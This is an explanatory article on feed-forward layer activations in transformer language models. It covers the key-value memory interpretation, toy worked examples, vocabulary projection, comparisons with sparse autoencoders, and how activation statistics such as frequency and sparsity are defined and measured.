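# Feed-forward activation statistics and the question of where language models store knowledge

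## What does a feed-forward layer compute, and what are its activations?

Feed-forward activation statistics summarize the numbers that a language model's feed-forward networks compute as the model processes text. Researchers record these numbers, count or average them, and compare the results across texts and models. Most of the interest comes from the conjecture that feed-forward networks store most of the facts a model learns in training. If they do, their activations should reveal something about where a fact is stored and when the model uses it. The computation is simple enough to do by hand, and several disputes in the field depend on its details.

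### Tokens, the residual stream and the two blocks of a layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, it picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 in the smallest GPT-2) and then revise these vectors through a stack of layers.

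In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. They say a component "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it, and "writes" when it adds a vector to it. Because every step is an addition, each contribution stays in the stream unless a later component subtracts it. An analyst can therefore split the final vector into separate terms and examine what each one did.

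Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: each of its parallel units, called heads, takes something from the vectors of earlier tokens and adds it to the vector of the current one. The feed-forward network, or FFN (many papers call it the MLP), processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for taking models apart, write the order of operations as

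x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

The FFN has no direct access to other positions, but its input includes information that attention has just brought in from them. Its activations therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the weights, which matters for anyone who wants to use them as a sign of memory.

In the standard transformer design, FFNs hold about two thirds of the parameters and attention the rest (Geva et al., 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). Their size alone makes them a natural place to look for stored facts.

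### The FFN as a sum over neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues write the computation, without its bias terms, as

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position. Most models rescale it first, a step that this notation also leaves out. K and V are weight matrices with the same number of rows, often four times as many rows as x has entries, and f is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. One row of K together with the matching row of V makes up a neuron. The row of K is the neuron's key vector, k, and the row of V is its value vector, v. The same formula then becomes a sum over neurons:

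FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how far x points in the direction of the key, f converts that into the activation, and the activation sets how much of the value vector the layer adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues call mᵢ the memory coefficient because they interpret the layer as a memory in which keys detect patterns and values hold the associated content. This interpretation rests on separate experiments.

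A toy network with three neurons and two-dimensional vectors shows all the steps. Let x = (1, 2), and let f be ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Neuron | Key | x · key | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |

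The contributions add up to (1, 1), which is the FFN's output. The layer adds it to x, so the residual stream becomes (2, 3).

Training fixes the keys and values. Once the model is in use, only the activations vary from token to token, which is why researchers record them. However, an activation doesn't include the length of the value vector. In the toy network, an activation of 0.1 on neuron 3 would move the output about as far as an activation of 0.85 on neuron 2, because neuron 3's value vector is so much longer. To find the dominant neurons in a layer, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, ranked them by the absolute activation multiplied by the length of the value vector. Many of the usual statistics omit the length.

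### Activation functions and the gated form

ReLU has the convenient property that a neuron is either off, at exactly zero, or on. Later models replaced it with smoother functions. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Swish, also called SiLU, multiplies z by the logistic function of z. Both stay close to ReLU when the input is far from zero and differ from it near zero:

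| Input z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GELU | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 |
| Swish | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 |

GELU's small negative values can noticeably change the output. When GELU replaces ReLU in the toy network, neuron 3 has an activation of −0.16 instead of 0, and the output drops from (1, 1) to about (0.37, 0.50). The effect would normally be smaller in a network with thousands of neurons and no single oversized value vector. But exact zeros are rare with GELU, so counting "active" neurons requires choosing a threshold.

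The bigger change came with gating. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested FFNs in which each neuron has two vectors on the input side, a gate vector g as well as a key k. In the variant called SwiGLU the activation is

m = Swish(x · g) × (x · k)

Suppose neuron 1 of the toy network has the gate vector (1, 0) and the key (1, −1). The gate gives Swish(1) = 0.73 and the key gives −1, so the activation is −0.73 and the layer subtracts 0.73 times the value vector from the stream. Activations cannot be negative under ReLU and never fall below about −0.17 under GELU, but a gated neuron's activation has no lower bound. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that a weakly negative gate output flips the sign of the product, so a key reading of −1 with a gate output of −0.27 yields a positive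 activation. They also note that reversing the signs of both the key and the value vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated activation is therefore partly a convention and can only be interpreted together with the value vector.

Shazeer's gated layers have three weight matrices where the older ones have two, so he cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, to keep the total size equal. Models with gated layers still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU baseline. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since argued, from an analysis of two-layer networks and some experiments on larger ones, that gating mainly helps networks fit the training data faster. They describe SwiGLU as the default in modern language models. Ten of the twelve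 models Gerstner and Schütze examined use it, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and the two Gemma models use a similar layer with GELU in the gate.

Gating also makes the word "activation" ambiguous, since a researcher can record the gate's output, the key's reading or the product of the two. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, considered attributing answers to either factor and chose the key's reading, which is ungated, because it picked out better neurons in their tests. Below, "activation" means the product, which scales the value vector. Chen, Dejl and Toni mainly studied Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, or roughly 352,000 activations per token.

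Some large models split each FFN into many smaller ones, called experts. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how a small component called a router selects and weights the experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. In Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026). The neurons in the other 120 have no activation on that token because the router did not select their experts, even if their keys would have matched the input.

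### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

After the last layer, the model turns the final residual stream vector into words by first taking its dot product with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities. Researchers can apply the same two steps to a vector from the middle of the network, such as a neuron's value vector, to see which tokens get the highest probabilities. This is called vocabulary projection, and it is usually called the logit lens when the vector is an intermediate state of the residual stream.

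Suppose the toy network has a vocabulary of three tokens: "Warsaw" with output vector (2, 0), "London" with (0, 2) and "and" with (−1, −1). The value vector of neuron 1, (1, 0), gives them scores of 2, 0 and −1, or about 84%, 11% and 4% after softmax. Geva and colleagues (2022) show that, before normalisation, a neuron multiplies each token's weight by the exponential of the neuron's activation times the token's score. With an activation of 1, neuron 1 multiplies the weight of "Warsaw" by about 7.4. With the gated activation of −0.73, it reduces the weight to less than a quarter of its original value, although the value vector and the projection are the same.

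In real models the results are often readable. One GPT-2 value vector has "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens. Human annotators in the same study connected 37% of top tokens in GPT-2 to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size, so the projection finds real patterns but leaves most tokens unexplained. It also assumes that vectors inside the network use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues warn that this assumption holds fairly well for the residual stream but less reliably for components inside the FFN, and that a projection approximates what the final layer could decode.

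### Answers from the weights and answers from the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which a model gets from the prompt, typically from a retrieved document. If a model is given only the question "What is the capital of Poland?" and answers "Warsaw", the answer must come from its weights. If the prompt first gives a document stating that the capital is Warsaw, the same answer could have come from either source. Experimenters therefore tend to use false documents. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran 31 models on prompts that first state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask the question. Answering "Warsaw" then indicates that the model used its weights,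 while "London" indicates that it used the prompt.

This test needs a control, since a model may repeat the document only because it never learned another answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models (an open research family) with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors in their set, even when asked without a conflicting statement. Adding text to the prompt can also affect answers in ways other than supplying a fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Cheng and colleagues that models dropped an answer learned in training in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant.

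The two cases overlap inside the network. Attention has to carry "London" from the document to the position where the model produces its answer, but the FFNs run at every position whatever the prompt. In later layers, they operate on a vector to which attention has already added the copied word.

Recording activations only shows what happened, so researchers also intervene. Ablation means setting a component's output to zero or to its average and observing how the model's answer changes. Scaling means multiplying an activation by a factor, above one to strengthen the neuron's contribution or between zero and one to weaken it. In the ReLU toy network, setting neuron 2's activation to zero changes the output from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and doubling it gives (1, 2).

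Much of this work assumes, as Chen and colleagues put it, that a transformer stores its knowledge primarily in the FFN layers. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most FFN neurons from the part of the model they analysed without much change in its predictions, and suggests that attention weights may hold more knowledge than this assumption allows. In the formula, the keys and values stay fixed while the model runs, and the activations alone determine how much of each value vector enters the stream. So if facts do sit in the FFN weights, the activations should show which of those weights a model is using, on which token, and whether it is using them at all when the answer is already in the prompt.

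## What does it mean to call feed-forward layers a key-value memory?

Feed-forward layers were first called a memory because their formula is almost the same as that of an earlier design, the neural memory. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) describes a model that stores a set of inputs as vectors. To look something up, the model takes the dot product of a query vector with each stored vector and turns the results into probabilities with softmax. It then uses the probabilities as weights to average a second set of vectors, one for each stored input. The first set of vectors acts as keys, and the second set acts as values.

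If both sets are fixed weight matrices, K and V, the memory and the FFN look like this in the notation of Geva and colleagues:

memory(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

The one difference is normalisation. Softmax makes all coefficients positive and makes them sum to one, whereas ReLU and its successors act on each neuron separately. In the toy network, softmax would give activations of 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035 instead of 1, 2 and 0, and the output would be about (0.36, 0.46) instead of (1, 1). The lack of normalisation also makes it worth counting active neurons, since with softmax all neurons would be active on every token and their activations would always have the same sum. In a ReLU layer, the output is zero when the input matches no key and can be large when it matches many.

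In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) made the two formulas identical by replacing ReLU with softmax, which turns the FFN into attention over vectors that are the same for every input. They then removed the FFN and added these fixed key-value pairs to the keys and values that attention computes from the context. Their language models performed as well as ordinary transformers. This shows that a transformer can work with a memory in place of its FFNs, but, as Geva and colleagues remark, it reveals little about what the FFNs in an ordinary transformer do.

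### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value represents the words likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 dataset.

They first computed the neurons' activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training data ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). They then sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in total, and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

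The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. The top prefixes of one key in layer 1 ended in "substitutes", while those of a key in layer 16 were about television shows and shared no obvious wording. The researchers also deleted single tokens from the top prefixes of 1,600 other keys. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, which fits the students' labels.

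Even a readable key may not have a single meaning. Most of the top prefixes for one neuron in layer 5 end in "press", but some are about a player who has to press a button and others are about someone talking to the press. With 3.6 patterns per key, such mixtures must be common.

The students also read only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, so an average neuron must be active on at least ten million training tokens. A neuron could have a clear theme in its top 25 and none in the rest. *MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes a more interpretable FFN, raises other objections to this line of work. It argues that the link between a token and a neuron can shift with the context, and that mining prefixes by hand is laborious and does not show how much the supposed memories matter for the tasks people use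 models for.

### What the values contain

To test the other half of the conjecture, Geva and colleagues projected each value vector onto the vocabulary and compared its top-ranked token with the token that followed the neuron's strongest trigger in the training data. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, to a maximum of 3.5%. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

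The gap is large, but the baseline is a uniformly random token, and always guessing a common word such as "the" would also do far better than 0.0004%. Even in the best layer, at least 96% of neurons had a value whose top-ranked token was not the word that followed. The low rates in the early layers are hard to interpret, because vocabulary projection may not be valid there.

The researchers also selected the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the value's top token followed at least one of the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated its key. One value's top token was "part", which followed 92% of its key's top prefixes, such as "owing in large". Another's was "line", as in "ship of the line". These are memories of a sort, but they store set phrases rather than facts about the world.

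### How the values combine

Each neuron's value vector is only one term in the sum that forms the layer's output. On 4,000 prefixes unseen in training, Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each layer's output with the top token of each of its 4,096 value vectors. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the value vectors' top tokens in at least about 68% of cases.

For example, suppose we add the token "Europe" to the toy vocabulary, with output vector (1.5, 1.5), and two neurons contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first contribution gives "Warsaw" a score of 2 and "Europe" 1.5. The second gives "London" 2 and "Europe" 1.5. Their sum, (1, 1), gives "Warsaw" and "London" 2 each and "Europe" 3, so the layer's top token is "Europe", which neither neuron ranked first.

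When a single value did match the layer's top token, that token was a common function word like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very common patterns and that everything else requires a combination of neurons.

Layers combine in a similar way. About a third of the model's predictions were in place in the residual stream after the first few layers. When an FFN did change the leading token, the new one was usually a third candidate and rarely the FFN's own top token. The researchers conjectured that FFNs mainly veto the leading candidate.

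Their 2022 follow-up suggested the opposite. Geva and colleagues measured how much the ten dominant neurons in each layer raised or lowered the scores of particular tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons added a mean of 1.3 to the score of a token that rose to first place and stayed there, and the neuron that raised it most added 8.5. They added a mean of 0.1 to the score of a token that lost first place. So they hardly pushed that token down, and it fell because they pushed other tokens above it. In the last few layers, however, the dominant neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score.

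In the same study, Geva and colleagues revised the account of what values contain, concluding that they promote general concepts, such as breakfast or pronouns, and don't simply predict a particular token. Graduate students labelled the top 30 tokens of 160 value vectors from the WikiText model and 120 from the smallest GPT-2. In the WikiText model they connected 55.1% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors, a wider gap than in GPT-2. A vector had 1.5 concepts on average in the WikiText model and 1.1 in GPT-2, and this held in all layers, including the lower ones, whose values had almost never matched the next word. Whole FFN outputs, which sum the value vectors, were much harder to interpret. The students could connect only 19.7% of the tokens in the WikiText model and 11.8% in GPT-2 to a concept other than function words and punctuation.

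Labels of this kind might reflect only the reader's interpretation, so an intervention is better evidence. The researchers chose ten GPT-2 value vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", fixed the neurons' activations at 3, and gave the model prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When software chose the ten vectors by grading their tokens for toxicity, the share fell only to 52.7%. The value vectors promote roughly what their projections suggest, at least when someone picks them carefully. But the experiment forced the activations to a high value, so it doesn't show what these neurons contribute when the model runs normally.

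Both studies used models without gating. Gerstner and Schütze compared each gated neuron's input vectors with its value vector, using the weights alone. In all 12 of their models, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to have a value that points the same way as the key, so they strengthen the direction they read. In later layers the tendency reversed, and neurons more often remove that direction, which resembles the exception in the last layers of GPT-2. "Memory" is a loose description of both types, because these neurons amplify or cancel their input rather than look up an associated item. Gerstner and Schütze's example of what a neuron with a related but different value might do, "Ireland" to "Dublin", is closer to the everyday meaning of remembering a fact.

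### Attention and FFNs as two memories

Attention also compares a query with keys and returns a weighted sum of values, so each transformer layer has two memories with different contents. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, describe attention as a short-term memory and the FFN as a long-term memory. Attention's keys and values come from the current context and disappear when the model has finished, while the FFN's come from training. In their account, the gate in newer FFNs is an extra factor that strengthens or weakens a match.

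They then ask how precisely each memory retrieves. In the simplest kind of associative memory, the model multiplies each value by its key and adds all the products into one matrix S. Multiplying S by the key kᵢ gives

S kᵢ = vᵢ(kᵢ · kᵢ) + the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ · kᵢ) over all other pairs j

The first term is the value the model wants, scaled by a number. The rest is noise from the other pairs. It vanishes only if all keys are at right angles to each other, and a space with d dimensions has room for only d such keys. Beyond that, the amount of noise depends on how the memory turns a dot product into a coefficient. Zhong and colleagues calculate the expected ratio of noise to signal, in terms of squared length, for N pairs of random vectors:

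| Matching rule | Noise relative to signal | With N = 4,096 and d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product alone | N / d | 4 |
| ReLU (FFN) | N / 2d | 2 |
| Exponential (attention) | N / exp(2(√d − 1)) | less than 10⁻²² |

The last column uses the dimensions of the WikiText model. ReLU halves the noise by discarding negative matches, but this still leaves twice as much noise as signal. With the exponential, which is softmax without the normalisation, the noise practically disappears. Even with 64 dimensions, the size of an attention head's keys in the smallest GPT-2, the ratio of noise to signal would be about 0.003.

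Zhong and colleagues suggest that this imprecise rule is useful to FFNs. Attention often has to find one specific token in the context, such as a name, so it needs a sharp match. An FFN has to compress the whole training corpus into a fixed number of weights, and a loose match lets it keep several unrelated facts under the same key, though this makes recall noisier. As evidence, they cite an Anthropic experiment that replaced ReLU with SoLU, an activation function that combines the plain dot product with the exponential. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the model did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

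This is a single observation, and a change of activation function can hurt a model for other reasons. The calculation also assumes random keys and values and a query identical to one of the keys, and neither assumption holds in a trained model. Zhong and colleagues present the work as closer to a blog post than a formal research paper. Still, if the hypothesis is right, stored facts would be harder to read off individual neurons, because the features that give an FFN its capacity would also make its activations ambiguous.

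### Raw neurons against sparse autoencoders

Many researchers had already concluded that neurons are too ambiguous to study directly. Their main alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature has one meaning. A related tool, the transcoder, is a sparser network that learns to imitate an FFN.

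Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the extra network is worth using. They treated each FFN neuron as a feature, with the activation as its strength and the value vector as its direction, and evaluated the neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tried a version that keeps only the ten highest activations on each token, and repeated some tests on untrained models with random weights.

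In the automatic interpretation test, a language model reads texts on which a feature is active, summarises what they have in common, and uses the summary to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. The probing test trains a simple classifier on feature activations to recognise properties such as sentiment. The separation test measures whether an edit to 20 features can disentangle two properties that usually occur together in the data, such as gender and profession. These are the scores for a middle layer of each of two models, and higher is better:

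| Test | Model | SAE | All FFN neurons | Ten highest only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Interpretation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Probing | Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Probing | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Separation | Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Separation | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

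Ye and colleagues conclude that the neurons come close to the SAEs, since most of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds and layers. The neurons also did better on a test of whether a simple concept, such as "begins with S", ends up split across many features. But the last column of the table shows that on interpretation, the neurons of the trained Gemma model beat those of a random network by only 0.03. Random weights score 0.68 on this test, so it can't distinguish very much, and this high floor probably explains part of the similarity between neurons and SAEs. The version with ten neurons nearly matches the SAEs on interpretation, but those ten account for only 16% of the variance in the FFN's output in Gemma and 24% in Llama.

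One of the researchers also read the ten strongest texts for 50 features from each method, without knowing which method each feature came from. The methods produced similar numbers of features that stood for a concept: 8 for the raw neurons, 9 for the ten-neuron version, 9 for the SAE and 11 for the transcoder. Most of the others were unreadable, including 36 of the 50 raw neurons and 35 of the 50 SAE features. This seems to contradict the 2021 study, which found a pattern for every key. The results may differ because the 2021 study required only three similar prefixes out of 25 to count as a pattern, or because Gemma is larger and uses gating. Even if raw neurons are "nearly as interpretable as SAEs", about seven in ten of those sampled had no clear meaning.

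The two approaches also differ in what they find. Of the 9,216 neurons in the Gemma layer, 41% had no close counterpart among the transcoder's features, and 66% of the transcoder's 16,384 features had no close counterpart among the neurons. Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the transcoder had broken the neurons down into simpler parts or invented features that the model doesn't have.

Neurons and SAE features can also be compared by how many of them a model needs to get a task right. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on choices such as "are" or "is" after "The parents", kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour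 almost perfectly. This is as compact as the best SAE result. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the FFN's output vector, which mixes the contributions of all neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead reduced the number needed by a factor of about 100.

### Many facts per neuron, many neurons per fact

A feed-forward layer can store far more associations than it has keys. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that an FFN with m neurons that works on vectors of length d can store on the order of m × d associations, apart from logarithmic factors. When they trained small networks to store associations with at least 99% accuracy, the capacity grew as predicted. Each layer of the WikiText model has 4,096 keys, and m × d is about 4.2 million, although the logarithmic factors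 would make the capacity considerably lower.

In the construction behind the proof, the keys are random and every value vector is a weighted sum over all the associations in the memory, so no neuron belongs to a single association. This is compatible with the calculation by Zhong and colleagues, in which noise overwhelms the signal even with 4,096 pairs, because they measure how accurately the memory reproduces a value vector. Nichani and colleagues require only that the right token get the highest score, which can happen despite a lot of noise. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a single attention layer with no FFN can store the facts in their synthetic task if it has enough parameters. Capacity alone is therefore no reason to expect facts to be stored in the FFN.

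Trained models show the same sharing on a smaller scale. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) decomposed the activations of Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 layers into groups of neurons that tend to be active together. Related concepts, such as the days of the week, shared a core set of neurons, and each day had a few neurons of its own that promoted or suppressed it. Amplifying such a group steered the model's text towards the concept more reliably than amplifying an SAE feature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, large-scale systematic comparisons are still scarce.

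Some groups of neurons don't seem to store anything in the ordinary sense. In *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial task and found separate groups of neurons for adding numbers and for picking the largest. Disabling one group impaired one operation but not the other. The formula describes these neurons just as well as a neuron that completes "owing in large" with "part".

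The FFN formula makes the key-value description, "pattern in, vector out", true of every FFN, even one with random weights. Experiments were needed only to show that the patterns and vectors in trained models often make sense to a human reader. There are exceptions, such as neurons that respond to a token's position instead of its content. Neither claim implies that one neuron holds one fact. A high activation means that the input matched a key, but several unrelated pieces of text may match the same key. The FFN then adds that key's value to hundreds of others, and the top token of the sum may not be the top token of any single value. Researchers who speak of "knowledge neurons" for a particular fact therefore need evidence beyond the formula.

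## Which activation statistics are measured, and how?

Llama-2-7B has 352,000 activations per token, so a sample of 20 million tokens yields about seven trillion numbers. Researchers reduce these to a few statistics for each neuron or each token. They choose a text sample, run the model on it, record every neuron's activation at every token, decide which activations count as active, and summarise the results. Running the model and recording activations takes fairly little compute. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, surveyed models with up to 66 billion parameters on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time. Choosing the text and defining "active" are harder, because both choices can change the results a great deal.

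### Three neurons, four tokens

Suppose three ReLU neurons have these activations on a text of four tokens:

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Frequency | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation ratio | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | | | |

Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, so it describes a row of the table. Neuron C has a frequency of zero, so it is dead, at least on this sample. The activation ratio is the share of neurons that are active on a token, so it describes a column. Researchers often average this ratio over a whole response, for example to compare answers with and without a retrieved document. The variance of a neuron's activations is their average squared distance from the mean, which for A is (1 +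 1 + 9 + 1) / 4 = 3. Sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, here 7 out of 12, or 58%.

A and B have the same mean, although A responds strongly to a single token and B adds the same vector at every token. Their frequencies differ, but frequency ignores the size of activations. If A's one activation were 0.01 instead of 4, its frequency would still be 0.25. Variance also distinguishes A from B, but it is zero for both B and C, even though B writes to the residual stream on every token and C never does.

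Averaging over a layer loses more information. The average frequency of the three neurons and the average activation ratio of the four tokens are both 5/12, because both count the same five non-zero cells out of twelve. If a layer has an average activation ratio of 10%, one neuron in ten may be active on every token while the others are dead, or every neuron may be active on a tenth of the tokens. Distinguishing these cases requires statistics for individual neurons or a measure of how evenly activation is spread across them, such as knowledge entropy, which uses the neurons' average activations.

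The activation ratio also doesn't show which neurons are active, so two tokens can have equal ratios and no active neuron in common. The Jaccard similarity measures this overlap as the number of neurons active on both tokens divided by the number active on at least one. It is 1 for tokens 1 and 2, and 1/2 for tokens 1 and 3. The same formula can compare two neurons by counting tokens instead. Neurons A and B are both active on one of the four tokens where at least one of them is active, so their similarity is 1/4. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) applied the Jaccard similarity to LLaDA, a model that drafts a whole text at once and revises it over many steps. About a fifth of its activations counted as active at every step, but the overlap with the first step's active set fell quickly, so the active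 neurons were changing while the ratio stayed about the same.

A gated neuron's positive and negative activations can cancel in the mean, as when 2 and −2 average to zero. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore average absolute values in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They also standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that neurons with generally large activations don't dominate. This suits their aim of finding groups of neurons that respond to the same texts, but it removes information about which neurons change the residual stream most, since a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.01 then looks the same as one that varies between 0 and 10.

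These statistics also omit the length of the value vector, which affects the norm, or length, of the FFN's output. Suppose A's value vector is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 3). On token 3, the FFN's output is (4, 3), which has a norm of 5. On the other tokens the norm is 3. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines a neuron's impact as the norm of the change in the FFN's output, over all tokens of a text, when the neuron's activation is set to zero. This impact equals the length of the value vector times the square root of the sum of the squared activations, which gives 4 for A and 6 for B, although B's largest activation is a quarter of A's. The norm of the whole output can also mislead, because neurons' contributions may cancel. If B's value vector were (−4, 0), the output on token 3 would be zero even though both neurons were active.

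### When does a neuron count as active?

The simplest rule is to count every activation that isn't zero, but it works only with ReLU, because exact zeros are rare with its successors. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 gated neurons per layer. On an average token, 911 of these neurons were non-zero when the gate used ReLU, and all 5,632 were when it used Swish. The two versions scored about the same on a set of reasoning tasks (46.4% and 47.1%), so we can infer very little about what the models can do from the difference in the count.

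In a layer without a gate, it is better to count a neuron as active when its activation is above zero than when it is not zero. *The Sign Code* (2026) builds on the fact that GELU and Swish, like ReLU, preserve the sign of their input. Given the same input and weights, an ungated neuron would therefore be above zero on the same tokens with any of the three functions. Some recent work, such as *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025), a study of the neurons behind value-related behaviour, still uses the above-zero rule and writes the FFN without a gate.

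In gated layers, counting activations above zero misses large negative activations, which also write to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" only when its activation is negative. The count also depends on the sign convention. Suppose a gated neuron has activations of 0.05, −3, 0.02 and 0.04 on four tokens. Its frequency is 0.75, but the count leaves out the only large activation. Reversing the signs of both its key and value vectors doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it turns the activations into −0.05, 3, −0.02 and −0.04 and lowers the frequency to 0.25. Counting absolute values above a cut-off, such as 0.1, gives 0.25 in both cases.

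One difficulty with using a cut-off is that the right value depends on the neuron. *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) examined the inputs to the activation function in several models, including Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. For an average neuron, 65% of these inputs fell into a band that covered only 18–20% of the neuron's full range. Most inputs are close together and a few extreme ones are far away, so a small shift of a cut-off inside the crowded band can reclassify many tokens.

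Small values can also matter, so a researcher can't assume that everything near zero is noise. Swish never goes below about −0.28, but *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that reversing the sign of the negative outputs in a specially selected 2% of a model's neurons raised its perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Setting the same neurons' positive outputs to zero raised it less. Reversing a sign changes an output by twice its size, so it is a larger change than setting that output to zero. These neurons were also unusual, so the result may not hold for typical ones.

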